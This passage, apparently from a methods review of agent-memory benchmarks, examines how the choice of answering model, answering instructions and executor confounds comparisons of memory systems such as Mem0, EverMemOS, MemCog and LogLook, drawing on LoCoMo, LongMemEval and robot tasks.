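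The rest of the grid looks similar. Changing the answerer moves the score by 6.8 to 8.1 points, depending on who wrote the memories, and changing the writer moves it by 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on who answers. A team using this system could therefore have a cheaper model write the memories and spend its money on the answerer. Every row uses ContextFact's design, so the grid does not show the effect of switching to another memory system.

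The part of the improvement that comes from the answerer also depends on the type of question. With Qwen's memories, replacing Qwen with Opus as the answerer added about 5 points on single-hop questions, 10 on multi-hop questions and 28 on open-domain questions, which require common sense as well as information from the conversation. On a benchmark with more open-domain questions than LoCoMo's 96, more of the improvement would have come from the answerer.

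### Does the ranking survive?

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, found that it largely does. They tested when memory systems update a fact and when they keep the old one. For example, a confirmed handover should change a project's owner in memory, but a teammate helping out temporarily should not. The test has 56 such histories and 224 questions about the current value, the previous value, who supplied it and what conflicted with it. Gemini-3-Flash answered the questions from six systems' stored memories, and Qwen3-32B then answered them from the same memories.

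| Memory | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-32B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 88.4% | 72.8% | −15.6 |
| Cognee | 81.7% | 68.3% | −13.4 |
| LangMem | 65.2% | 60.3% | −4.9 |
| Graphiti | 62.5% | 61.6% | −0.9 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 51.8% | −8.5 |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 41.5% | 0.0 |
| Full history | 88.8% | 78.1% | −10.7 |

Only LangMem and Graphiti changed places, and their scores with Gemini were too close to tell apart statistically. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, is 0.94. Ding and Wu conclude that their results reflect the stored memories rather than the answerer.

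That reading fits the order of the systems, but the gaps between them changed a great deal. A-MEM's lead over Mem0 shrank from 46.9 points to 31.3. This is an interaction of 15.6 points, which a rank correlation cannot measure. A-MEM also went from matching the full history to scoring five points below it.

The likely reason is that Qwen is poor at questions about where information came from. Even when given the full history, Qwen answered only 41.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 73.5% for Gemini. A-MEM and Cognee preserve much of this source information, so their scores drop most when the answerer cannot use it. Mem0's score drops less because it kept little of that information in the first place.

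*IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answer questions about digital building models, and found that the highest-scoring memory system changed with the answering model. Each of the 143 tasks requires a fact from an earlier conversation and a live query of the building model. For example, an embodied-carbon estimate might combine quantities from the building model with an emission factor that the user once mentioned. Grok-4.3 wrote all the memories. When it also answered the questions, Mem0 scored 32.4%, a file-based memory 24.5% and the graph-based system Graphiti 21.0%. When Gemini-3.5-Flash answered from the same stored memories, all three scores rose and the file-based memory scored highest.

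Since Mem0 had led the file by 7.9 points, switching to Gemini must have raised the file's score by at least 7.9 points more than it raised Mem0's. The file is a page of notes that goes into the prompt whole, and the agent can open the original messages it cites. Mem0 returns only what the agent searches for, and Gemini sent it an average of 8.1 queries per task, compared with 1.7 for Grok. Changing the model therefore changed the retrieved text as well as the reasoning about it, so the gains cannot be attributed to reasoning alone. Giving Gemini the text that Grok had retrieved would show how much of Mem0's gain came from the extra searches.

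The reversal is also less certain than the general finding that the answerer matters. Du and colleagues tested whether each system gained from the change of model, and the gain was clear for Mem0 and the file but not for Graphiti. They did not test whether the file's lead over Mem0 under Gemini could be chance. Mem0's earlier lead under Grok was about 11 tasks, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped. Even with Grok still answering, the file led Mem0 by 54.4% to 52.4% when the systems stored only the user's messages.

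The score gaps between systems help reconcile the two studies. Most neighbouring systems in Ding and Wu's ranking had scores far apart, and the only pair that swapped places was 2.7 points apart. A modest interaction between memory system and answerer is enough to reverse a small lead. The systems in *IFCMemoryBench* were closer together, and the new answerer also changed how the agent searched.

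A memory design can also keep its lead while the size of that lead varies. Huang and colleagues ran ContextFact with and without its summaries of people, objects and events. The version with summaries scored higher overall in all 25 pairings of writer and answerer, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. On multi-hop questions, using memories written by Qwen, the summaries added 1.4 points when GPT-4.1-mini answered and 7.1 when Sonnet 5.0 answered. Researchers who used only GPT-4.1-mini as the answerer might have concluded that the summaries were barely useful for combining facts.

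With the summaries, Qwen answered three fewer of the 96 open-domain questions correctly, while Opus, given the same summaries, answered two more. In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues examined nine open-domain questions that Qwen got right without the summaries and wrong with them. In seven cases, the text Qwen received still contained the relevant clues, but Qwen failed to draw the inference or left out part of the answer. With so few questions, the difference between Qwen and Opus may be due to chance. But the seven cases show that a score can fall after a change to the memory even when the model still receives the relevant evidence.

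He and colleagues used a crossed design to measure how sensitive memory systems are to the answerer. They had three models write the memories and the same three answer from each version: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna. Their point of comparison was raw-history retrieval. They compared each system's drop when a weaker model answered with the drop for retrieval:

[Y(memory, strong) − Y(memory, weak)] − [Y(retrieval, strong) − Y(retrieval, weak)]

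This is the same interaction, with raw-history retrieval in place of memory B. It was positive for many systems, which He and colleagues interpret as extra fragility introduced by memory processing. A positive value can also be read more favourably, since it means the system's score rises more than retrieval's when a strong answerer replaces a weak one. Only the individual scores show whether the system scores lower than retrieval with the weak answerer or higher with the strong one.

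Their scores also changed noticeably when only the writing model changed, whereas ContextFact's hardly moved, possibly because their weakest writer was a 4-billion-parameter model, far smaller than Qwen3.5-27B. ContextFact's scores may stay this close together only when the writers are above a certain level of ability.

### Is memory or the answerer the bottleneck?

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, conclude that memory systems do badly mainly because of poor memory design, not the ability of the base model. This seems to be the opposite of what Huang and colleagues concluded. The AMA-Bench benchmark has questions about logs of agents doing tasks such as browsing websites, editing code or playing games.

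Their comparison of memory systems uses Qwen3-32B as the base model throughout and includes a baseline in which the model reads the whole log. Many of the systems scored below this baseline, which supports half of the conclusion. Since the same model did better when it read the log itself, those systems must have lost or hidden something it could have used.

The other half, that the base model matters less, does not follow from a comparison with only one base model. The same systems would have to be run with at least one more. GPT 5.2 by itself scored 72.26% on the benchmark, while AMA-Agent, the memory system that Zhao and colleagues propose, scored 57.22%. These results may differ in more than the model, so the 15-point gap does not measure the answerer's contribution. But the gap is larger than AMA-Agent's lead of about 11 points over the best existing memory system, so it is hard to treat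 the choice of model as minor.

Studies that vary both factors give some support to the view that memory design matters more. In Ding and Wu's results, the systems were 46.9 points apart with Gemini, while changing the answerer changed no system's score by more than 15.6 points. Huang and colleagues' results also fit this view when different memory designs are compared. In their main LoCoMo test with GPT-4.1-mini, Mem0 scored 62.14% and ContextFact 87.27%, a gap of 25 points. Their small spread of 0.7 to 1.9 points came from changing the model that wrote the memories, a much smaller change than replacing the memory system.

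These ranges depend on which memory systems and answerers the evaluator included. Without Mem0, the range across memory systems in Ding and Wu's test would shrink from 46.9 to 28.1 points, and adding a much weaker answerer would have widened the range across answerers. Anyone who calls memory or the model "the bottleneck" therefore needs to name the alternatives compared. For a team deciding what to improve, the useful comparison is between the memory system and the model that the team could actually switch to.

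### Gains over no memory

Some papers report how much a memory system adds to the no-memory floor:

G(m, a) = Y(m, a) − Y(none, a)

This gain can change even when the memory works exactly as before, because the floor also depends on the answerer. Results from He and colleagues on MINT-Eval show the effect for raw-history retrieval with a single search. No language model writes or searches in this setup, so only the answerer changes:

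| Answerer | No history | Retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.3% | 25.8% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.8% | 28.6% | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5% | 29.9% | 21.4 |

Replacing Qwen3.6-27B with Luna raises the score with retrieval by 1.3 points but raises the floor, the score without retrieval, by 4.7, so the gain falls by 3.4. Someone who saw only the gains might think retrieval had got worse. The floor may have risen because some of the answers were in Luna's training data, since about a fifth of the questions concern Wikipedia revisions and GitHub commits. Luna may also be better at guessing.

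On PersonaMem-v2, a multiple-choice test of how well a model uses what it knows about a person, replacing Qwen3.6-27B with Luna also changed the score with memory. The floor rose by 2.9 points, but the score with retrieval fell by 1.7, so the gain fell from 21.2 points to 16.6. He et al. found that Luna often chose a generic answer over an almost identical personalised one, apparently because it avoids relying on stereotypes or private information. Luna also scored lower than Qwen3.6-27B when both received exactly the right evidence (69.7% against 72.9%), so better retrieval would not close the gap.

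When an evaluator compares two memory systems with the same answerer, the floor (the score without memory) cancels out because it is the same for both systems, but it does not cancel when the gains come from papers that used different models. A paper that claims a gain over no memory should therefore report the scores with and without memory, both measured with the same answerer and prompt.

### When one answerer is enough

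One shared answerer is enough when the claim is only about that answerer. A company that has already chosen its model can compare memory products with that model alone, as long as it repeats the test when it changes models. One answerer may also be enough to rank two systems that are very far apart, such as A-MEM and Mem0 in Ding and Wu's test. The size of the lead would still apply only to that answerer.

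Showing that one memory system is better in general requires testing the systems with at least two answerers. The second answerer is especially important when one system leads by only a few points, when the systems return very different kinds or amounts of text, or when the answerer writes its own search queries. Showing that memory matters more than the model also requires a second answerer, because a test with only one cannot measure the model's effect.

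The two answerers should differ in ability and come from different developers, and at least one should resemble the model that people will use with the system. The evaluator should publish the score for every combination of system and answerer, because an average can hide the fact that one system wins with the weaker model and another wins with the stronger one. In that case, the evaluator should leave the choice to readers, who know which model they will use.

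## Standardising the answering instructions

Two evaluators can use the same answering model and still get different scores because they give it different instructions. The memory system EverMemOS's developers gave GPT-4.1-mini the complete conversation history, and it scored 91.21% on LoCoMo. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 80.87% for the same model, also with the complete history. The teams used different judges, and Ding and colleagues tested only about four-fifths of the benchmark, so the instructions may not be the main cause of the gap.

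One LoCoMo question asks whether James, one of the speakers, lives in Connecticut. He never says where he lives, but he mentions adopting a dog from a shelter in Stamford, which is in Connecticut. In *EverMemOS* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the answering model inferred "likely yes" from the shelter's location, and all three judges accepted the answer. If the instructions had allowed only explicitly stated facts, the model would probably have said it did not know, even with the same memories.

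### What the instructions can change

Many answering prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning. Mem0's LoCoMo prompt, which Feng and Fan reproduce, requires the model to first read every memory, note the relevant ones and give late entries as much weight as early ones. This should help with questions that combine several facts, because the model is less likely to stop at the first match. In EverMemOS, GPT-4.1-mini wrote about 770 tokens per LoCoMo question at the answering stage, according to Hu and colleagues' token counts. The reference answers are usually a few words long, so most of that text must be reasoning.

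Other instructions apply to only one type of question. The testing toolkit EvalScope adds a sentence to LoCoMo questions that ask when something happened: "Use DATE of CONVERSATION to answer with an approximate date." The sentence helps the model turn a phrase like "last week" into a date. It also reveals the type of question, which a real user would not do.

Some systems go further and process the retrieved text differently for each type of question. Ding and colleagues built a module that does this before the text reaches the answering model. It works out what kind of answer is needed, then extracts the relevant facts, does calculations in ordinary code, or has a model reason through the evidence. Adding the module to five existing memory systems raised the accuracy of all five, although it doesn't change what they store or retrieve. Giving every system the same answer prompt would not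 remove this advantage, because the module runs before the prompt. An evaluator who wants to standardise answering therefore has to check every step after retrieval.

Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, tested a similar aid on LongMemEval-S but changed the retrieved text at the same time. The package contained more sessions than the baseline, an index computed from them and instructions for using the index. The index listed events in date order, gave priority to the user's most recent statements and collected possible items for counting questions. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 474 of 500 questions correctly with the package and 454 with only the baseline sessions, a gain of 4.0 points (95% interval 2.2 to 6.0). In 18 of the 23 questions that went from wrong to right, the baseline text had lacked some of the evidence. The extra sessions therefore probably account for most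 of the gain, but separating their effect from that of the index and instructions would require runs with only some of these parts.

When the score counts shared words, the format of an answer can matter as much as its content. The usual measure is F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the reply and the reference answer. If the reference is "7 May 2023", a reply of just those three words scores 1. "Caroline went there on 7 May 2023" scores 0.6, and "Caroline told Melanie that she went there on 7 May 2023" scores 0.43. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) counts a LoCoMo answer as correct if F1 is at least 0.5, so the longest reply would count as wrong. To prevent this, the evaluation includes an instruction to answer concisely for each question type.

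Chanhnourack found that this effect could look like a memory gain. On LoCoMo, the full package raised average F1 by 2.02 points in one run and 0.66 in another when the scorer used the model's whole response. When the scorer used only the final answer line, the differences became −0.04 and −0.70, and both intervals included zero, so the apparent gain depended on the text around the answers. An LLM judge avoids F1's penalty for extra words but may favour longer replies, because they have more chances to include the expected answer.

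Changing the answering instructions does not always have a large effect on scores. *Memanto* (2026) kept retrieval fixed and replaced its answer and judge prompts with those of another memory system, Hindsight. It reports gains of 2.2 points on LongMemEval and 0.1 on LoCoMo. Because the judge prompt also changed, even these small gains may not come from better answers.

### The generic-protocol diagnostic

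A generic protocol is one set of answering instructions for all systems and questions, with no rules tuned to a system or question type. An evaluator might simply ask the answerer to use the supplied text, reply briefly and admit when the text does not contain the answer. The test compares this protocol with each system's native instructions, which are the ones its developers supply:

1. Build each memory store once and save the text that the system retrieves for each question.
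2. Answer every question from the saved text using the system's native instructions.
3. Answer the questions again from the same text using the common instructions.
4. Answer them from the full history, once with the common instructions and once with the strongest native instructions.

The answering model, its settings and the judge stay the same throughout. Y(m, p) is the score of memory *m* with instructions *p*. C is the common set of instructions, and N is system A's native set.

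| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Y(A, N) − Y(A, C) | The effect of A's own instructions when the retrieved text stays the same |
| Y(A, C) − Y(B, C) | The difference between memory systems A and B under common instructions |
| Y(full, N) − Y(full, C) | The effect of A's instructions without any memory system |
| Y(A, N) − Y(full, N) | A's gain or loss against the full history when both use A's instructions |

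Suppose A scores 84% with its own instructions and 76% with the common ones. If A's instructions also raise the full-history score by eight points, they probably help the model answer questions in general, and any other system could adopt them. If they do not change the full-history score, they probably help the model read A's particular format. Subtracting the full-history gain from A's gain gives the interaction between memory and instructions, just as for memory and model.

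When comparing several systems, the evaluator may find that the strongest native instructions belong to a system other than A. Giving those instructions to the full-history baseline shows whether A beats the best result available without a memory system. The evaluator should choose the instructions on a separate set of questions, because trying five prompts on the test questions and keeping the highest score would favour the baseline by chance.

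### EverMemOS's lead over the full history

The evaluation by EverMemOS's developers shows why the full-history baseline needs the same instructions as the memory system. With GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model, EverMemOS 1.0.0 scored 92.32% on LoCoMo, 1.11 points above the full-history baseline, or about 17 of the 1,540 questions. The developers ran each memory system with its own official answer prompt, but the evaluation's documentation doesn't specify a prompt for the full-history baseline.

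If the baseline had a plainer prompt, EverMemOS's instructions could account for some or all of its lead. Running the full-history baseline with EverMemOS's prompt would test this, and the lead would disappear if the baseline's score rose by little more than a point. Penfield Labs finds the same weakness in published LoCoMo comparisons generally, because each system uses its own answering prompt and sometimes a different model.

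The memory system may still be worth using to save tokens. EverMemOS passed about 2,300 tokens to the answering model per question, compared with about 20,300 for the full history. But a developer who also wants to claim better accuracy needs to show that the system scores higher than the full history when both use the same prompt.

In their later paper, Hu and colleagues report a higher score for EverMemOS, 93.05%. Their main LoCoMo table has no full-history row, and EverMemOS's strongest competitor there is Zep, at 85.22%. Every system used the same answering model, but Zep, Mem0, MemOS and MemU kept their own prompts. The 7.8-point lead over Zep therefore includes any effect of the different prompts as well as that of the memories.

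### Memory formats that need their own instructions

EverMemOS's developers give a good reason for keeping each system's own prompt. Most memory systems attach the date of the conversation to a memory, but Zep attaches the date of the event. If someone says on 2 March that "Anna ate a burger yesterday", Zep dates the memory 1 March and keeps the word "yesterday". An answering model that assumes this is the conversation date will count back another day and give the last day of February. Zep's own prompt prevents this mistake. With a common prompt, Zep could lose marks on temporal questions despite storing and retrieving the correct date.

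Running both sets of instructions shows how much they affect the scores. If Zep's score drops sharply under the common prompt, mostly on temporal questions, the model is probably misreading what Zep's dates mean. If the full-history score drops by about as much, the native prompt was probably also helping the model reason about dates in general. Publishing only the native result would credit Zep's memory with any general help from its prompt, but the common result alone would hide Zep's value to a customer who uses it as intended.

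An evaluator can also reduce the problem by letting each memory system supply a short factual description of its format, such as "dates show when the event happened". This description is part of the memory interface because it explains what the returned text means. Advice on how to reason, such as "check every memory twice", is part of the answering instructions and should be the same for all systems.

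Alternatively, the system can return dates that need no explanation. Ding and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite entire memory programs, improving on earlier versions. Two of the resulting programs scored 79.84% on LoCoMo's temporal questions with GPT-4.1-mini. With the weaker Qwen3-30B, the program that converts expressions such as "yesterday" into calendar dates before answering fell to 70.93%, while the one that leaves this step to the answering model fell to 43.80%. Qwen also took over the programs' other model calls, so the date conversion may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a system can depend less on special instructions if its output is clearer.

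### Several drafts instead of one answer

A system's answering procedure may also involve several model calls. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, tested whether using several calls helps predict what a person will say in an interview. They used 1,768 questions that 188 people answered in the second half of their interviews. A model wrote two memories of about 100 words from each person's earlier replies. The concrete memory kept facts such as particular purchases or experiences. The trait memory described the person in general terms, without specific objects, places, events or numbers.

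Gemini 3.6 Flash then predicted each reply from each memory under two conditions. In the one-shot condition, it wrote a single answer. In the fusion condition, it wrote three independent answers and combined them in another call. A judge model scored each prediction 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 by comparing it with the person's real reply. Qin and colleagues chose the main comparison, fusion against one-shot with the concrete memory, before any scoring.

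| Comparison | Difference in score | 95% interval | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete minus trait memory, one-shot (earlier experiment) | +0.0158 | 0.0044 to 0.0271 | Yes |
| Fusion minus one-shot, concrete memory | −0.0123 | −0.0189 to −0.0056 | Yes, main comparison |
| The same comparison with a second judge | −0.0066 | −0.0138 to +0.0006 | No |
| Whole record minus concrete memory, one-shot | +0.0253 | 0.0154 to 0.0353 | No |

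Fusion made the predictions slightly worse. The loss is equivalent to dropping one grade on one question in 27, and 1,472 of the 1,768 pairs were ties. With the trait memory, fusion lowered the score by only 0.0023, which could be chance. The two fusion effects differ by 0.0100, but this difference did not pass the stricter threshold that Qin and colleagues had set for their secondary comparisons. The experiment therefore does not establish that fusion's effect depends on the memory.

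Even a small effect of this kind can hide a memory gain of similar size. In the experiment that crossed both memories with both procedures, the concrete memory beat the trait memory by 0.0140 with one-shot answers. If an evaluator had used fusion, the worse procedure, for the concrete memory and one-shot answers for the trait memory, the lead would have shrunk to 0.0017 and the memories would have looked equally useful.

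The evidence is weaker than the main interval suggests. The second judge found only about half the loss, no people rated the predictions, and the researchers had already used these participants' data during development. The whole record may have beaten the concrete memory because it was about three times as long. Extra calls could also be more useful on questions whose answers a program can check.

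They can do harm on factual questions too. Chanhnourack added a verifier, a step that checks a draft answer and can change it. It corrected three wrong answers but spoiled 11 of 58 correct ones. The answering model was already right on about 476 of LongMemEval-S's 500 questions. At that rate, the verifier would spoil about 90 correct answers across the benchmark, and it could fix at most about 24 wrong ones.

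### When nobody asks the agent to remember

Most memory benchmarks ask direct questions about the past, which cue the agent to search its memory. In ordinary conversation, it may have to search without such a cue. For example, a user who once mentioned a peanut allergy might later describe plans for a restaurant dinner without asking about allergies.

In *MemCog*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how instructions affect both kinds of recall. Their system, also called MemCog, stores information about a user on linked pages that the agent can browse. Its Proactive Reasoning Protocol is a set of instructions for the agent to look for related memories whenever a person, place or topic might connect to one, and to follow links past the first result. They ran MemCog with and without the protocol on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and their own ProactiveMemBench, which has 500 remarks that should each prompt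 the agent to recall three earlier memories.

| Test | With protocol | Without protocol | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo accuracy, GLM-5.1 | 89.83% | 89.48% | −0.35 |
| LoCoMo accuracy, GPT-4o-mini | 92.66% | 91.84% | −0.82 |
| LoCoMo accuracy, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.98% | 92.87% | −0.11 |
| LongMemEval accuracy | 95.80% | 95.00% | −0.80 |
| ProactiveMemBench recall, GLM-5.1 | 59.51% | 44.90% | −14.61 |
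| ProactiveMemBench precision, GLM-5.1 | 87.58% | 77.81% | −9.77 |

Recall here is the share of expected memories that the agent brings up, and precision is how relevant the judge finds its choices. The protocol made almost no difference to direct questions but greatly improved unprompted recall, so an evaluator who tested the instructions only on LoCoMo would have concluded that they were unnecessary. However, for remarks that required connecting several memories, recall was higher without the protocol (50.79%) than with it (46.03%).

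Li and colleagues also gave the competing systems instructions for unprompted recall. This makes the comparison much fairer, because much of MemCog's lead could otherwise have come from the prompt alone. With these instructions, an agent reading the full history reached 56.52% recall, only three points below the complete MemCog and almost 12 points above MemCog without its protocol. The competitors' instructions still differed from MemCog's, so the comparison does not use a fully common protocol.

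MemCog's protocol changes when and how far the agent searches, as well as the final answer. The stored pages are the same in both conditions, but the retrieved text differs, so part of the gain may come from searching.

The shared instructions for this kind of test must not reveal that a remark depends on memory. Penfield Labs describes an example from LoCoMo-Plus, an extension of LoCoMo, in which a user mentions adopting a rescue dog and later asks what pet food to buy. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) argues that naming the task type in the prompt does not suit such cases. An evaluator can instead tell every system, in the same general terms, that it may use past conversations, and leave the agent to recognise when one is relevant.

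## Replacing the executor, and testing agents that act

Even with good instructions, an answerer can receive the right memory and still get the last step wrong. Suppose a user has moved house, and the memory system returns the old and new addresses with their dates. An answerer that gives the old address has failed to apply the simple rule of taking the newest value. A program would apply that rule without error, so running it on the same memory shows whether the memory contained the information needed to answer.

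The component that carries out this last step is the executor. It may be a language model that picks the newest fact or a controller that moves a robot's arm. In the gold-executor test, the evaluator puts a correct program or procedure in its place:

1. Run the agent as usual and save what the memory system returns for each question.
2. Write a procedure that gives the right result whenever its input is right, and check it on inputs known to be correct.
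3. Run the procedure on the saved memory output.
4. Record for each question whether the usual executor succeeded and whether the gold executor did.

Y(m, e) is the score of memory *m* with its usual executor, and Y(m, g) is its score with the gold executor. The difference Y(m, g) − Y(m, e) estimates how much the usual executor loses. The remaining failures, 100% − Y(m, g), come from earlier stages or from mistakes in the answer key. Those earlier stages often include a language model that turns retrieved sentences into values, because a program usually cannot read the sentences itself. That model's mistakes still affect Y(m, g).

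The term "gold executor" has no settled meaning, and papers that use "oracle" replace different components. In *WorldGuide* (2026), which covers a model that generates videos of tasks such as cooking, oracle actions replace the planner and leave the executor and memory unchanged. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "Oracle" for an unchanged agent that receives the correct memories, which is closer to gold evidence. In RoboMME, a robot benchmark used in *LogLook* (Jiang, Tong and Bing, 2026), "oracle subgoals" replace the planner and its memory, while the "oracle skill interface" replaces the controller. Of these, only the skill interface is a gold executor in the sense used here.

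### A newest-fact rule written in code

*Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) replaced the last step on MemoryAgentBench's questions about selective forgetting. Each history is a numbered list of facts, and the prompt says that higher numbers mean newer facts. BM25 retrieved ten facts for each question, and GPT-4o-mini used them in three ways. In the first, it read the facts and answered in one call. In the second, one call listed every fact that matched the question, without choosing between them, and another call chose the newest. In the third, the model again listed the matching facts, but a line of code picked the one with the highest number. The table gives accuracy on 100 single-hop questions at each length of history.

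| After retrieval | 6K tokens | 32K | 64K | 262K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 63% | 70% | 75% | 61% | 67.2% |
| Model lists matching facts, model chooses | 70% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 76.0% |
| Model lists matching facts, code chooses | 71% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 78.0% |

The complete change added 10.8 points on average and 21 at the longest history. Replacing only the executor, from the second row to the third, added 2.0 points on average and none at the longest history, so GPT-4o-mini could usually pick the newest fact once it had a clean list. The other 8.8 points came with the step of making the list first. That step also changed the prompt, the output format and the temperature (from 0.7 to 0), so the separation may not explain all of that gain.

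The average understates the executor's effect in cases where it had more than one fact to choose from. Only 205 of the 400 cases had two or more facts on the list. The code was right on 196 of these and the model on 184, a difference of 5.9 points. In the other 195 cases, the run with the model got four more right, probably because Reddy and Challaram extracted the facts again for each run instead of reusing one list. The lists agreed 96–100% of the time, but even small disagreements matter when the overall difference is eight cases.

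When code made the choice, 22% of the answers were still wrong. Reddy and Challaram looked at about 30 of these errors. In roughly half, the model had listed a fact about the wrong subject or the wrong relation. The needed fact was missing from the ten retrieved in only about a tenth. In a second run, GPT-4o made the lists in place of GPT-4o-mini, with the same search method and code, and average accuracy rose from 78.0% to 94.8%. Most of the errors that remained with the gold executor therefore arose at answer time rather than in the memory.

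The score with a gold executor is also not a strict upper limit. When GPT-4o-mini answered directly, it got 42 of the 400 cases right that the version with code got wrong. The strict listing step sometimes discards a valid fact that a model reading freely would have used.

### When the rule or the answer key is wrong

A newest-value rule is correct only for questions about current values. Reddy and Challaram tried the same procedure on 45 LongMemEval questions about updated information, using session dates in place of fact numbers. The direct answers were right on 29 questions and the procedure on 26, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The procedure missed five questions that the direct answers got right. Three needed a "yes" or "no", but the procedure returned the supporting fact, which the scoring rule did not accept. Another asked for the previous value, and the last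 required combining events over a period. The procedure was not a gold executor for these five questions, since it would have failed them even with perfect memory.

A fixed procedure can also lower the accuracy of a model that does not need it. For multi-hop questions, Reddy and Challaram had a model split the question into steps and applied the newest-fact rule after each step. On the shortest histories, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% by itself and 52% with the procedure, because an error in the first step usually made the later steps wrong too.

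Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, removed the language model altogether. Their program reads the whole numbered list with 35 sentence patterns, keeps the newest statement about each subject and relation, and follows links between facts to answer multi-hop questions. It correctly answered 642 of the benchmark's 800 questions (80.25%), with 94.0% correct on single-hop questions and 66.5% on multi-hop questions. They developed the patterns on the shortest list only, and the program scored 74.5% on the other three.

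They then sorted the 158 failures. In 78 cases, the expected answer was reachable through current facts, but the program took a wrong path or gave up. In 13, it could not parse a statement it needed. In the other 67, the answer key appeared to contradict the benchmark's own rule. For example, one list gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, but the expected answer to a question that depends on the capital is New Delhi. A perfect program that followed the rule would fail nearly all of these 67 questions, so it could not score much above 92%. These questions make up about a third of the multi-hop questions at the longest history. Counting every remaining failure as a memory failure would therefore attribute apparent errors in the answer key to the memory.

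The program can also be used to check how a retrieval agent handled its evidence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a version of the benchmark's BM25 agent with GPT-4o-mini as the answerer. For 496 questions, the ten retrieved passages contained every statement the program had used, but the agent answered only 262 correctly. The other 234 are only a rough count of answering failures, because the program may have been wrong on some of them too. The count still suggests that better retrieval alone would have fixed far fewer of the agent's errors than one might assume from its overall score of 35.6%.

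### Robots that remember and then drop the cube

A robot can remember its task perfectly and still fail because its gripper misses the object. Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing two memories for GPT-6 Astra, which planned simulated tabletop tasks such as placing a cube on a target five times. The first memory was a note that the model rewrote at every step. In the second, called LogLook, software logged each action with the gripper's measured position and kept all earlier notes, and the model chose which camera frames to view.

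The first comparison used a learned controller, a neural network that turns short commands into arm movements. Both memories solved 104 of 128 episodes. Each solved seven episodes that the other failed, and the controller's empty grasps, stalls and late button presses decided 12 of those 14. In two episodes, replaying the same commands turned a failure into a success. The comparison with this controller therefore provided almost no information about memory.

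Jiang and colleagues then switched to the benchmark's motion planner, conventional software that computes a path to a position the model names, and ran 256 episodes:

| | LogLook | Rewritten note |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes solved | 237 (92.6%) | 234 (91.4%) |
| Failures in motion planning | 15 | 10 |
| Other failures | 4 | 12 |
| Tokens per episode | 40,500 | 71,300 |
| Images per episode | 46 | 114 |

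The success rates were close, and the difference appeared only in the causes of failure. At least 11 of the note's 12 failures outside motion planning came from what the model remembered or saw, compared with one of LogLook's four. In five episodes, for example, the robot completed a repetition that was missing from the next note's count, so it did one too many. If the episodes that motion planning ended are excluded, LogLook solved 98.3% and the note 95.1%, which widens the gap from 1.2 points to 3.2. The evidence for a difference is still weak. If the 16 remaining failures all fell in different episodes, a split of 4 to 12 would have a p-value of about 0.08. The savings in tokens and images are much clearer.

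An imperfect executor can even make a useful part of a memory look harmful. On 64 hard episodes, the complete LogLook solved 56, and a version that showed only the latest note solved 61. But motion planning caused all eight of the complete version's failures, while the reduced version had one failure from motion planning and two from other causes. Someone who looked only at the success rates would have removed the earlier notes.

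The motion planner was thus a better executor than the learned controller, but not a gold one, because its failures ended 2–12% of episodes in every configuration. Changing the executor also changed the model's commands from short phrases to exact positions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids both difficulties by scoring the robot's decision separately from its movement. In its ChainBench tasks, an early episode shows which drawer holds an object, later episodes add other records, and the robot must then choose between two closed drawers that look the same whichever is correct. A fixed controller then tries to carry out the choice.

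With memory, the system chose correctly in all 202 cases and completed 74.3% of the tasks, so all its failures were in movement. Without memory, it completed 39.1%, close to the 37% expected from guessing randomly between two drawers. The full-memory score necessarily equals the score with an oracle decision, because Luo and colleagues reused the same recorded executions in every condition, so the same choice always had the same outcome.

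### Does the decision depend on the stored fact?

A higher success rate with memory does not prove that the agent used the fact it needed, because switching memory on also changes the neural network's input, and any such change can alter its behavior. To test for this, Luo and colleagues varied the stored records in four ways. They repeated a record exactly, made the smallest possible change to a stored number, substituted another record with the same key fact, or substituted one with a different key fact.

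To check that the test would detect real use of a fact, it was first run with a scripted reader, a program that looks up the record and chooses accordingly. Across 401 ChainBench cases, the program's decisions changed only when a different fact was substituted. This control tests only the reading of carefully prepared records, not whether an agent would write or find such records itself.

The learned robot memories behaved differently. On a task that requires remembering a colour, exact repeats changed none of 388 paired outcomes, but the smallest numerical change, together with the procedure for installing it, changed 11.9%. Replacing the record with one that had a different colour had no clear additional effect over replacing it with one that kept the colour. An evaluator who had tried only the different-colour replacement would have seen outcomes change and might have concluded that the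 robot was using the colour. However, the robot was close to guessing on this task, so there may have been little memory use to detect.

### What the deployed agent will do

A gold executor shows what a memory makes possible, but the agent people use may benefit much less from the same memory. On a RoboMME peg-insertion task, GPT-6 Astra with LogLook succeeded in 92% of episodes with the motion planner and 12% with the learned controller. Even with the correct subgoals from the simulator, the learned controller succeeded in only 9 of 50 episodes (18%). A better memory would therefore do very little on this task for a team committed to that controller.

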